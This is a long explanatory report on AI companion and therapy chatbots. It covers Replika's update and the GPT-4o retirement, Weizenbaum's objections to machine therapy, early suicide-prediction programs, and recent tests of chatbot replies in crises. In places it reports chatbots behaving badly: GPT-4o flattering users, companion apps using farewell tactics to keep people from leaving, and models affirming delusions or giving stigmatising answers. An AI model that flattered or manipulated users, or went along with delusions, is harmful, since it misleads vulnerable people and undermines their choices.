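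De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums before the change with 9,721 posts after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Posts with phrases suggesting mental distress rose from 4 to 63, which is still under 1 per cent of the total. The posts show that some people suffered, but they can't be used to estimate how many because forum posts overrepresent angry and devoted users.

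Replika's former head of AI told Tong that the company had leaned into sexual content once it saw that this could bolster subscriptions, which Kuyda disputed. If the former head of AI was right, Replika removed something that sold, so companies don't always keep whatever holds users. They also face pressure from investors and regulators. Many venture capital firms avoid pornography, and a regulator can fine a company or shut it out of a country.

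In late March Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were", Tong reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning. He was delighted but worried that the developers would forget her as an obsolete model.

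Letting users restore the old version of a companion after an update seems to help only partly. De Freitas's team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the old version. Users who imagined an update that changed nothing averaged 8. In another experiment, even an improvement caused some mourning if it let the companion love 600 other users at once.

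### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had improved the personality of newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

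If that share is of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous October, it comes to about 800,000 people. It understates demand for the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers, so most users couldn't choose it.

Many people objected to GPT-4o's removal because they relied on it as a product, not because they were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from Keep4o, the campaign to save the model, after the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional bond. Others had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of posts and also found complaints about notice periods, replacements and trust in the company.

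Users called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, disputes that they had become less empathetic. Both claims could be right, since a rater can judge a new model's replies just as sympathetic while someone who has talked to an older model for a year finds them unfamiliar.

GPT-4o was also notorious for flattering its users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the revolt partly to the comparatively cold personality of its successor. OpenAI had trained the model to please people, which made it hard to withdraw. The company withdrew it anyway, which is evidence against the cynical view that it would always keep its most engaging product, though the cost of running old models may also have influenced the decision.

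The campaign to save GPT-4o hasn't ended. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that others could run it. Users would then no longer depend on OpenAI, but OpenAI could never correct or recall the model. Software developers could still reach most versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will also end, on 14 January 2027. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans are mourning that model too.

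### Ending a relationship with a product

Rules meant to prevent dependence can cause the same kind of loss. On 15 July 2026, China brought in rules that forbid chatbot providers from inducing emotional dependence. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; 姜, 2026) reports that, on the same day, at least two large platforms removed companions that users had created. A restaurant owner told her companion to wait for her to come home for dinner, and the app replied that the companion had been deleted. A student had nearly two weeks' notice but couldn't export her conversations, because another user had created the character.

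Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about such losses on five Reddit forums. People who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, while those who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion. This complicates the case for letting people switch back. A firm promise to restore the old version may comfort them, but a vague hope of its return could keep them searching for it. The researchers found no major platform that had deliberately designed an ending, and propose companions with a limited life from the start.

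*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait and suggests that what companies choose to optimise may be one cause. A subscription business has little reason to add an endpoint, but it could still give users several months' notice and a full export of their data at little cost.

### Why Woebot closed while companions grew

Woebot's makers shut down its app on 30 June 2025. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users that year, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. One explanation is that regulation and revenue favoured the less clinical product. In the United States, a program can count as a medical device and need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if its maker claims that it treats depression, but usually not if its maker offers it as a friend, even if depressed people use it every night.

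Darcy told the health news site STAT that Woebot shut down largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that AI was moving faster than the regulator. But as Woebot's founder, she had reasons to blame the regulator. Woebot was also at a disadvantage because it relied mainly on scripted replies, while anyone could talk to ChatGPT about almost anything for free.

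Two cases suggest that payment matters at least as much as regulation to a company's success. Pear Therapeutics had authorisation for three treatment apps, for addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in April 2023. Its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay. In England, by contrast, the chatbot that refers people to talking therapy is a certified medical device, and health services pay for it.

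Companion companies can avoid insurers because users pay them directly. Replika had 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023, who would have brought in about $17 million a year if they all paid the annual price. But companion apps don't always make money. Soulmate closed in 2023, and its users held digital funerals. The revenue explanation fits the evidence best, though evidence from a handful of companies isn't enough to rule out that people preferred the products that conversed better.

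### The companies' case

The companies can answer that adults choose these products, value them and can stop using them. OpenAI describes its principle as "treating adults like adults". Users of Replika and GPT-4o protested because companies took something away, and critics who call the products exploitative have to explain why users wanted it back. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that the industry exploits loneliness, but acknowledges that companions may also offer cheap support and a sense of care.

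Some users report large benefits. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3 per cent of Replika users credited it with helping to prevent their suicide. Such reports deserve some weight, although nobody can verify them and a survey of current users can't include anyone who died. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users. About 63 per cent contained some sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, but only 12 (10.5 per cent) showed observable harm. People who donate their conversations may differ from those who keep them private, and much harm would never appear in a transcript.

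Companies have also changed their products. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Character.AI, facing lawsuits over deaths, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and repeated this in January 2026 when it announced plans to show adverts. That promise matters more now because adverts give the company a reason to keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

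The appeal to choice is weaker when someone tries to leave than when he subscribes, because the farewell tactics work against a choice he has already made. Yet Karpas reports that most of the hundreds of American bills on chatbots focus on telling users that they are talking to a machine, which nearly all users already know.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test companions for harm. The orders seek information and do not allege wrongdoing. Italy fined Replika's owner €5 million in 2025 for failures in data protection and age checks, not for how it kept customers. A regulator that wanted to police how apps respond when users say goodbye could repeat De Freitas's audit every year, since it takes only 200 short conversations per app.

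## Whether some tasks should never be given to a machine

Weizenbaum would have objected even to a charity's chatbot that relieved depression, kept every conversation confidential and let people leave easily, though it would have neither the commercial motives nor the privacy problems of today's products. *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* (Ranisch and Meier, 2026) points out that by 1976 he had little doubt that engineers could build a therapy program. But he called using one "immoral", and wrote that nobody should substitute a computer for "a human function that involves interpersonal respect, understanding and love".

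That is a rule, and the book does little to argue for it. His reasons are clearer in the reply he sent to John McCarthy in April 1976, after McCarthy's hostile review. Taken together, the book and the reply give roughly this argument:

1. To treat someone as less than a whole person is to dehumanise him.
2. Therapy by computer leads patients to see themselves as mere objects.
3. This image of what a human being is would spread beyond the patients and do great damage to human culture.
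4. Relief from symptoms is not worth that price.
5. So nobody should offer therapy by computer, even if it relieves symptoms.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image", and added, "That, basically, is my objection to it." He didn't explain how this would happen to a patient, but he described how it happens to surgeons. After years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, he wrote, many surgeons come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Perhaps he thought that a patient whose grief was relieved by a machine might similarly decide that the grief was only a fault in a mechanism.

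Ranisch and Meier conclude that for Weizenbaum it didn't matter whether such programs helped patients, because the problem was that they were machines. This reading fits the sentence about respect and love, but not the reply to McCarthy, where his objection depends on how machine therapy affects patients. If patients finished it with a fuller sense of themselves as people, step 2 would be false and this argument would fail, though someone could still defend the rule on other grounds.

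### Lobotomy and the meaning of "cure"

McCarthy disputed step 4. He thought it would be moral to use programs as psychotherapists if they cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such programs.

Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. In a lobotomy, a surgeon cut connections in the front of the brain. One of its inventors won a Nobel Prize in 1949, and American doctors performed tens of thousands of lobotomies. Many patients became calmer and easier to manage, but also listless and unable to plan their lives.

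The lobotomy comparison is a fair objection to McCarthy, because a treatment can improve what doctors measure while destroying something they don't. But families and doctors could see what lobotomy had done to people, so the comparison is a reason to measure more than symptoms, not to believe in a harm that no measurement would find. Lobotomy is also irreversible, whereas a patient can stop using a program.

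Weizenbaum's second answer was weaker. He wrote that he couldn't see how a machine could "cure" people, if the word was interpreted reasonably and broadly enough. This could make his claim true by definition, because he could always say that a recovered patient wasn't really cured. To answer McCarthy properly, he would have had to say beforehand what, beyond scoring lower on a depression questionnaire, a cured patient could do that a patient treated by machine could not.

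### Why better machines do not refute him

McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied by quoting page 210, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. Lederberg (1976) had made a similar mistake in his review, where he wrote that Weizenbaum prophesied that machines would never significantly emulate human imagination.

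Weizenbaum claimed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that computers can make psychiatric and judicial decisions, and may even get some of them right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Since he granted that a machine might decide correctly, improving its accuracy doesn't answer his objection.

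In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) recalls trying ELIZA in the late 1960s and finding it dim-witted. He found all the recent chatbot therapy sessions he reviewed good and some brilliant, and he would have taken the therapists for highly skilled human clinicians. Such sessions would refute the claim that a machine could never talk like a good therapist, but Weizenbaum's objection didn't depend on that claim.

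In one of his best-known sentences, quoted in *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum argues that since we do not now have any way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this ban provisional, because the reason for it would disappear if engineers learned to make computers wise. Angus reads Weizenbaum as having stopped looking for an upper limit to machine intelligence and turned to what a machine has to leave out, which is human experience rooted in the body and in history. That limit would be permanent. Weizenbaum seems to have held both a provisional view about wisdom and a permanent one about respect and love, and progress could refute only the first.

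Language models also make "alien" a less obvious description than it was in 1976. They learn from what people have written, including letters, novels and accounts of therapy, whereas Weizenbaum had in mind a computer that learned from its own experiences. Still, they have only read about experiences such as childhood. A response in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that chatbots can't put themselves in another's place because they "have not lived a human life" and don't fear illness and death. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, opens with Weizenbaum's similar claim that no computer "can be made to confront genuine human problems in human terms". This may well be true of every language model, but the results of the MORTON trial suggest that some patients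 don't need a helper who has lived a human life.

Ranisch and Meier also report an objection by commentators, citing the novelist Stanisław Lem, that Weizenbaum confused whether machines can reproduce human abilities with whether this is desirable. This seems unfair, since he wrote that questions beginning with "can" could not settle the matter. They add that cars are no worse for not imitating legs. A car is fine for someone who wants to get to Santiago de Compostela, but it is no use to someone who wants to make the pilgrimage on foot. Similarly, most people with a phobia probably want to get rid of it, while some people in long-term therapy may value the process itself and going through it with another person.

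### Buchanan, Lederberg and Colby

The other three early critics attacked different steps in the argument. Like McCarthy, they had all worked at Stanford, and two of them, Lederberg and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, had built an AI program together. They knew the technology well but were not neutral about a book that criticised their field.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, challenged step 1. He argued that the idea of a "whole person" is harder to apply than Weizenbaum suggested, because we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous. He gave the example of voting, where an official who counts ballots should know nothing about the voters' troubles, and this dehumanises nobody.

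Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy contains an answer. He accepted that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while cutting, but thought that "somewhere in his inner being" the surgeon should keep seeing the patient as a whole person. Step 1 then becomes the more modest claim that someone involved must keep the whole person in view. A program may not be able to do that, but a clinician who supervises it can. This claim rules out much less. It allows MORTON in a clinic where staff know the patient, but still counts against a chatbot that someone uses with no other help.

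Buchanan was also troubled by Weizenbaum's reluctance to give reasons. Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain the duty to protect life from "the madness of treating everything as an object". Buchanan replied that it is just as mad to assume that one's own research decisions need no justification. Stephen Downes similarly finds Weizenbaum eloquent on the need for moral limits to science but weaker on where they should lie. Weizenbaum argued that we should reject projects that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, and projects with irreversible side effects that we can't entirely foresee, such as speech recognition.

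Neither of Weizenbaum's tests, disgust and unforeseeable side effects, has held up well. Surgeons now implant devices that let some paralysed people control a computer with signals from their brains, and most people find this moving, not disgusting. Buchanan noted that almost any research interesting enough to be used in the next century would have side effects nobody could foresee. Weizenbaum was right about the danger of speech recognition, but the side-effects test would also have stopped dictation software for people who can't type.

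Lederberg disputed step 3, the claim that a mechanical image of human beings does great damage. He wrote that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had never doubted that people possess a unique vital force. They thought their own people had more of it. In his view, those who study the mechanisms of life are too awed by its complexity to start holy wars. His examples show that cruelty doesn't need a mechanical view of people, but they don't show that such a view is harmless. Weizenbaum feared a gradual coldness, and the surgeons he wrote about weren't tyrants.

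Lederberg argued that people should treat a complex program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trust it because clever people designed it. This is good advice for judging whether a program works, and randomised trials apply it. But experience can only validate a program against a standard that somebody has chosen, and Weizenbaum's complaint was about the standard. Lederberg also accepted more of the book than his tone suggests. He found a "persuasive kernel" in the idea that compassion and judgement need a lifetime of being human and having shared love, and he warned against neglecting human responsibility for moral decisions.

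Colby called Weizenbaum's position "pseudo-moralizing" and thought it would be immoral to give up what the technology offered. He made his most original reply in a 1967 paper that Selmi and colleagues cite, arguing that it is dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into mental hospitals and that computers might help to rehumanise them. American state and county mental hospitals held more than 400,000 people at the time. Greist and Klein later added that critics of computer treatment often overlooked understaffed hospitals that did little more than sort patients, often for therapies that were unavailable or inefficient.

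On this reply, machine therapy could still make people feel like objects, but what matters is whether patients would feel more like objects with the program or without it. The scarcity argument rests on a similar comparison. For someone who spent the day on a crowded ward and saw a doctor once a month, twenty minutes with a program that asked about his family might have been the most personal attention he got. But Colby only showed that the hospitals were bad. A patient with access to a terminal would still have been living on the ward, and the program might have made it easier for the hospital to leave him there. Most of those hospitals have since closed or shrunk, so a defender of today's chatbots needs a new comparison, perhaps with a rushed appointment or months on a waiting list.

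### Tasks, judgements and responsibility

The dispute is easier to settle in particular cases if we distinguish between tasks, judgements and responsibility. Someone delegates a task when the machine does work to a standard a person has already set. They delegate a judgement when the machine has to work out what matters in a case no rule settles. Responsibility is the duty to explain an outcome to the people affected and change it if it is wrong.

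A program can't take on that duty, so an institution that tries to hand it over usually leaves nobody responsible for it. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves no basis for challenging it. The law may still hold somebody liable, but a patient who wants an explanation and a chance to dispute it needs a person to talk to.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asks in its report whether there must always be "a human in the loop". The answer depends on what the human does. A technician who checks that the program is running, a therapist who reads each reply before the patient sees it, and a manager who signs a monthly form are all in the loop in some sense.

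**A CBT exercise.** Two products can offer the same exercise but delegate different tasks to the machine. Selmi's team had decided the right answers to MORTON's quizzes beforehand, so the program only had to mark the patient's answers. This does not seem to make the patient an object, any more than the answers at the back of a textbook do. A language model that runs the same exercise in free conversation also has to judge what the patient says. If a woman types "My boss wants to get rid of me", the model has to judge whether the thought is distorted or accurate. Treating a true belief as a symptom would be a serious mistake, and arguably a dehumanising one.

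**A diagnosis** is a judgement, but a psychiatrist can take a program's advice and remain responsible for the diagnosis. Buchanan found a test for this in Weizenbaum's own book, which is whether a competent user understands the basis for the program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He wanted programs to show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Researchers at Stanford were then building MYCIN, which advised on infections and could list the rules behind its advice. A language model can also write out reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer, so Buchanan's test is harder to meet. The psychiatrist could instead use Lederberg's test and rely on the model's record. But suppose a model that is right nine times in ten suggests bipolar disorder in a woman who has barely slept since her twins were born. Her psychiatrist can't tell from that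 record whether the model gave enough weight to the twins as a reason for her lack of sleep.

**Comfort after a bereavement.** Who does the delegating matters here. A widow who talks to ChatGPT at three in the morning hasn't handed over a duty, but her brother has if he tells her to talk to it so that he doesn't have to ring. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University killed three students, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed its students about the importance of community and caring for one another. A note at the bottom disclosed that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were angry and the office apologised. They had expected someone to spend a few minutes thinking about them, which a chatbot can't do on the sender's behalf. Nobody had complained that the advice was wrong. Weizenbaum's rule about respect and love is strongest in such cases and doesn't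 need a claim about self-image to support it, but it gives no reason to take the chatbot away from the widow.

Patients can't escape a decision to commit them to hospital by closing the program. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who come to an emergency department in distress would seriously harm themselves within a month. A program flags 8 of the 10, but also 99 of the other 990. A hospital that detained everyone the program flagged would hold 99 people needlessly along with 8 who were in danger. A stricter threshold would detain fewer people but miss more of those at risk. No amount of data can settle which threshold is better, because the answer depends on how much liberty is worth giving up for how much safety. Weizenbaum wrote that there is "all the difference between deciding and choosing". In his terms, people have to choose the threshold before the program can decide who exceeds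 it.

Lederberg's test also works badly here. If the hospital detains a man, nobody finds out what he would have done at home, so experience can't easily show that the program was wrong about him. A risk score could still be useful to a doctor or judge as one piece of evidence. But someone who is about to lose his freedom is owed a hearing before a person who can listen to his side, change the decision and be blamed for it. Lederberg criticized Weizenbaum, but he insisted on human responsibility for moral decisions, so he would presumably have agreed, and the two men's views on this case were probably similar.

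### Does machine therapy change how people see themselves?

Step 2 is the premise that experiments can test most directly. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), Weizenbaum wanted to know how man had come to describe machines "as human-like, and himself as machine-like". Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested a closely related idea in five experiments. They proposed that people see a machine as closer to human when it seems to have feelings, and that this lowers their view of what people are like because the machine still seems less than fully human.

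The third experiment is the most relevant because it involved therapy. Kim and McGill had 651 people read about one of three invented services. EmpathicMind was a virtual therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind made medical diagnoses, and Mind Pre-check summarised survey answers before therapy. Participants then rated people in general on eight items, such as whether they were "mechanical and cold, like a robot". On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean a more dehumanised view, ratings averaged 3.12 after reading about the therapy program, 2.92 after the diagnosis program and 2.86 after the survey program. Reading about a machine that seemed to understand feelings therefore led participants to see people as less human, while reading about the diagnosis program made no clear difference compared with the survey program.

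Three of the other experiments looked at how people would treat workers:

| Participants | What they saw or read | Outcome | Machine with more apparent feeling | Machine with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 280 | An article on AI's emotional abilities, or on its emotional limits | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
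| 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, or one that summarises their details | Gave a 25-cent bonus to support service workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

These results are consistent, and Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance. But the effects are small, several only just reach statistical significance, and the researchers measured them minutes after people had watched a clip or read a short text. Nobody in the experiments received therapy from a machine. The gift-card result may also have arisen because the article on AI's limits raised readers' opinion of human beings, not because the other article lowered it. The article on limits told readers that machines lack the "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to understand people deeply. The therapy experiment doesn't have this problem, because its comparison text was a dull description of survey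 software.

In the remaining experiment, 451 people again watched the robot dance or do parkour, but some also read that it could see in infrared and X-ray. Among those people the effect reversed, and the dancing robot led to a less dehumanised view of others than the parkour robot did (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill think these unusual powers made people see the robot as a different kind of thing from a person, so they stopped judging the two together. It isn't obvious which robot a modern chatbot resembles, because it talks like a person but also answers within seconds, at any hour and on seemingly any subject.

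If they are right about the cause, Weizenbaum's worry applies least to the programs of his own time. MORTON, with its quizzes, would probably have been much less likely to blur the line between people and machines than a warm companion with a name and a voice. The evidence from longer use of a real companion is less worrying, though. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no overall harm to people's relationships after three weeks with Replika.

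These findings concern how people see others. Kim and McGill left self-perception to future research, but suggested that people might either come to see themselves as more mechanical too or defend their humanity by valuing whatever machines lack. They cite earlier work in which people treated emotion as especially fundamental to being human because machines seemed not to have it. That defence gets harder to maintain as machines appear more emotional.

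A randomised experiment in Singapore came closer to addressing Weizenbaum's question. After talking with GPT-4o about personal topics, people described their own personalities in terms closer to the chatbot's, at least for a short time. But rating oneself as slightly more agreeable is different from seeing oneself as an object, and talking to an agreeable person might have had the same effect.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the same course of CBT from a chatbot, a therapist or a book, and ask them to answer Kim and McGill's eight items about themselves before treatment, after it and six months later. The therapist group matters because CBT itself teaches a rather mechanical account of the mind, in which thoughts produce moods. If patients in all three groups came to see themselves as more machine-like, the cause would be CBT rather than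 the computer.

Even a clear result would leave step 4 open. If a man is no longer suicidal but rates himself a quarter of a point more mechanical than before, most people would say he is better off. Weizenbaum could answer that the harm falls on a whole culture over decades and that no trial of patients would detect it. He may be right, but then he needed some other evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit.

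### What people are willing to hand over

In the early 1980s the psychologist Ken Kerber asked more than 200 American undergraduates about different uses of computers. Tangorra reports that they approved of computers for processing bills and storing records, even records about criminals, but rejected them for making decisions, especially those that psychologists usually made. Many feared that computers were dehumanising. Kerber thought his students seemed to agree with Weizenbaum that such decisions need respect, understanding and love. He himself didn't think computer counselling had to be dehumanising, and he had helped write a program that guided students through personal dilemmas.

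The Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults a more direct question in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Seventy-nine per cent said they would not want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. But only 28 per cent thought such chatbots should not be available at all, the answer closest to Weizenbaum's. The most common answer, at 46 per cent, was that they should be available only to people also seeing a therapist. Like Kerber's students, these respondents seem to have been willing to give a machine part of the work as long as a person stayed in charge.

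In Pew's 2026 survey, more people expected chatbots to hurt lonely or troubled users than to help them, which suggests that the doubts have lasted. Many people use chatbots for support anyway, but that doesn't mean they approve. A teenager may confide in a chatbot and still think a person should be listening.

The surveys are hard to compare because Kerber asked about decisions and Pew asked about support. Someone could consistently welcome a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises and be appalled by one that commits patients to hospital, and a single question about "AI for mental health" wouldn't distinguish between these reactions. Public opinion can't show whether Weizenbaum was right about what people owe each other. It does count against his hope that every civilised person would feel the same disgust, because in 2022 nearly seven in ten Americans were willing to let at least some patients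 use a chatbot for support.

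## Crisis, error and who answers for the outcome

Most people in those surveys wanted a person to stay in charge of the machine. That matters most when a user is in danger, because a bad reply could contribute to a death, and somebody should have to answer for it.

ELIZA had no safeguards. The published DOCTOR script has no keyword for death or suicide, so the program would have treated "I want to die" like any other wish and asked what it would mean to the user if he got to die. Weizenbaum had little reason to plan for this because he never offered the script to patients, but people who built programs for patients had to.

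### How early builders limited the risk

In 1982, Selmi and colleagues planned to test MORTON by interviewing every volunteer at length and accepting only those with mild to moderate depression and no psychosis. They would offer the program to the comparison group afterwards only if early results suggested that it had done no harm. These rules protected the volunteers, but the screening also excluded the people in most danger, so MORTON's good results don't show how it would have worked for someone in crisis.

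David Gustafson, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, expected some users to be in trouble and planned for it. His program Barney taught teenagers in schools and youth clubs about stress, drugs and sex. He told Tangorra that the part on stress began with questions about the user's state of mind. If the answers suggested serious trouble, Barney switched to a list of services, showing when each was open and how private it was, so that the user would have "a sense of what's going to happen to him".

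Another safeguard was to drop a function whose errors were too dangerous. *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* (Greist, Klein and colleagues, 1983) reports that the developers of a Missouri system stopped using it to predict which patients were dangerous. A wrong prediction could keep a harmless patient locked up or let a dangerous one out.

Many early programs ran in clinics and universities, where the computers were, so staff were nearby. People using programs on home computers didn't have this protection. In the early 1980s Bob Reitman, a Californian psychiatrist, wrote some forty self-help programs for home use. He did not intend them for people with psychosis, but he couldn't check who used them. Today's chatbots have the same problem with far more users.

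### Greist's suicide interview

In 1973 Greist and his colleagues described a computer interview for people with suicidal thoughts. They tried it on 22 patients, who preferred it to talking to a doctor. The program also estimated how likely each patient was to attempt suicide. In a separate comparison using past cases, it predicted attempts more accurately than clinicians did.

The program combined a patient's answers using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability with new evidence. Suppose one in ten suicidal patients later attempts suicide, or odds of 1 to 9. If an answer is three times as common among those who make an attempt as among those who don't, a patient who gives it has odds of 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. A second answer that is twice as common raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. Greist's team took these ratios from experts' estimates, not from counts of patients.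 In its simplest form, the method also treats every answer as separate evidence, so it would count hopelessness twice if two questions measured it.

The evidence that the program beat clinicians is thin. In a comparison published in 1974, the computer was better at identifying patients who attempted suicide but slightly worse at identifying those who did not. A program could get this result just by predicting attempts more often, and if it predicted one for every patient, it would miss none. Time's *A computer may know* reported on 72 cases in which both the computer and therapists had made predictions, but the computer's success was based on three patients.

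The most striking figures come from a trial with only 30 patients. *A probabilistic system for identifying suicide attempters* (Gray, 2013), a summary of a 1977 paper by Gustafson, Greist and others, reports that the computer identified 75 per cent of the attempters and the clinicians 22 per cent. If the computer and one clinician each made a single prediction per patient, no number of attempters up to 30 could produce both percentages. Perhaps several clinicians judged each patient, or some judgements were missing. Either way, one or two patients could have changed the result a lot.

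Later research supports the claim but makes it less impressive. Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, interviewed 102 people in hospital after self-harm, and the computer again predicted better than the psychiatrist. But clinicians predict self-harm poorly. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a pooled analysis in which they failed to identify 69 per cent of the people who later harmed themselves.

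Nobody else has been very good at predicting suicide either. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 patients admitted to a veterans' hospital. Many items in their assessments were associated with later suicide or attempts, but every effort to identify the particular people at risk failed. The review *Suicide risk assessment* cites an analysis of 365 studies, which found that prediction had not improved in 50 years. That analysis may understate what a good assessment can do, because it looked at risk factors one at a time, whereas a therapist weighs many together.

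The interview's more lasting value may be that it always includes questions about suicide, which clinicians sometimes avoid because they wrongly fear that asking could prompt it. Greist, Mundt and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive value of baseline electronic Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, analysed a later computer interview that 8,837 people had taken in drug trials and other research. People who reported more severe suicidal thoughts at the start were more likely to report suicidal behaviour later. Both reports came from the same program, so the link may partly reflect some people's greater willingness to disclose such things to it. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the interview.

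Even so, they wrote that only clinicians could provide the treatments "and caring that reduce suicides". If a doctor reads the result and acts on it, a computer interview only has to identify who is at high risk. A chatbot often has nobody to pass the result to, so it also has to manage the danger. Greist's results don't show that a program can do that.

### What the 2025 tests found

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, gave language models ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. They used a single question to judge whether each reply was appropriate. In one message, for example, someone who had lost a job asked for information that could help with a suicide, and a reply failed if it supplied the information. The researchers also gave the models detailed instructions on good therapy,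 to show them at their best.

Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93 per cent of the time, while no model reached 80 per cent. The models almost always handled mania well, and about 80 per cent of their replies to suicidal messages were appropriate. They did worst on delusions, where about 45 per cent of GPT-4o's replies were appropriate. When a user wrote that he was dead, every model's reply invited him to say more, and none stated that he was alive. Commercial therapy bots did worse than GPT-4o, giving appropriate answers only about half the time.

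The researchers also tested for stigma by describing a person with a mental illness and asking, for example, whether the model would be willing to work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38 per cent of the time, and one of Meta's Llama models did so 75 per cent of the time. It is hard to know what this means for patients, since chatbots don't choose whom they work with. But a model whose answers portray people with schizophrenia as likely to be violent may well give bad advice to them or their families.

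Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated this test on later models and added four conditions. More capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatising answers, but the reasoning they wrote before answering did not improve. One model, for instance, accepted a depressed woman into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to reject her. Models told to act as therapists also tended to treat ordinary worries as symptoms.

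Claude Opus 4.5 did this least, but it also labelled the reasoning, so the labels may be biased towards its own style. The study came from BetterHelp, which sells therapy with human therapists and so competes with chatbots.

### The first reply and the ones after it

Current models nearly always take the important step of recommending outside help when a user first discloses suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with such a disclosure (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in the first reply in 99.7 per cent of them, usually with the name or number of a crisis service.

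The scripted user then refused outside help, and refused again after each reply that still recommended it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

Even after giving up on referral, the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this phase. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. A tenth mention of a helpline may not help a person who has already refused it nine times. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their study measured what chatbots wrote, not what happened to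 users.

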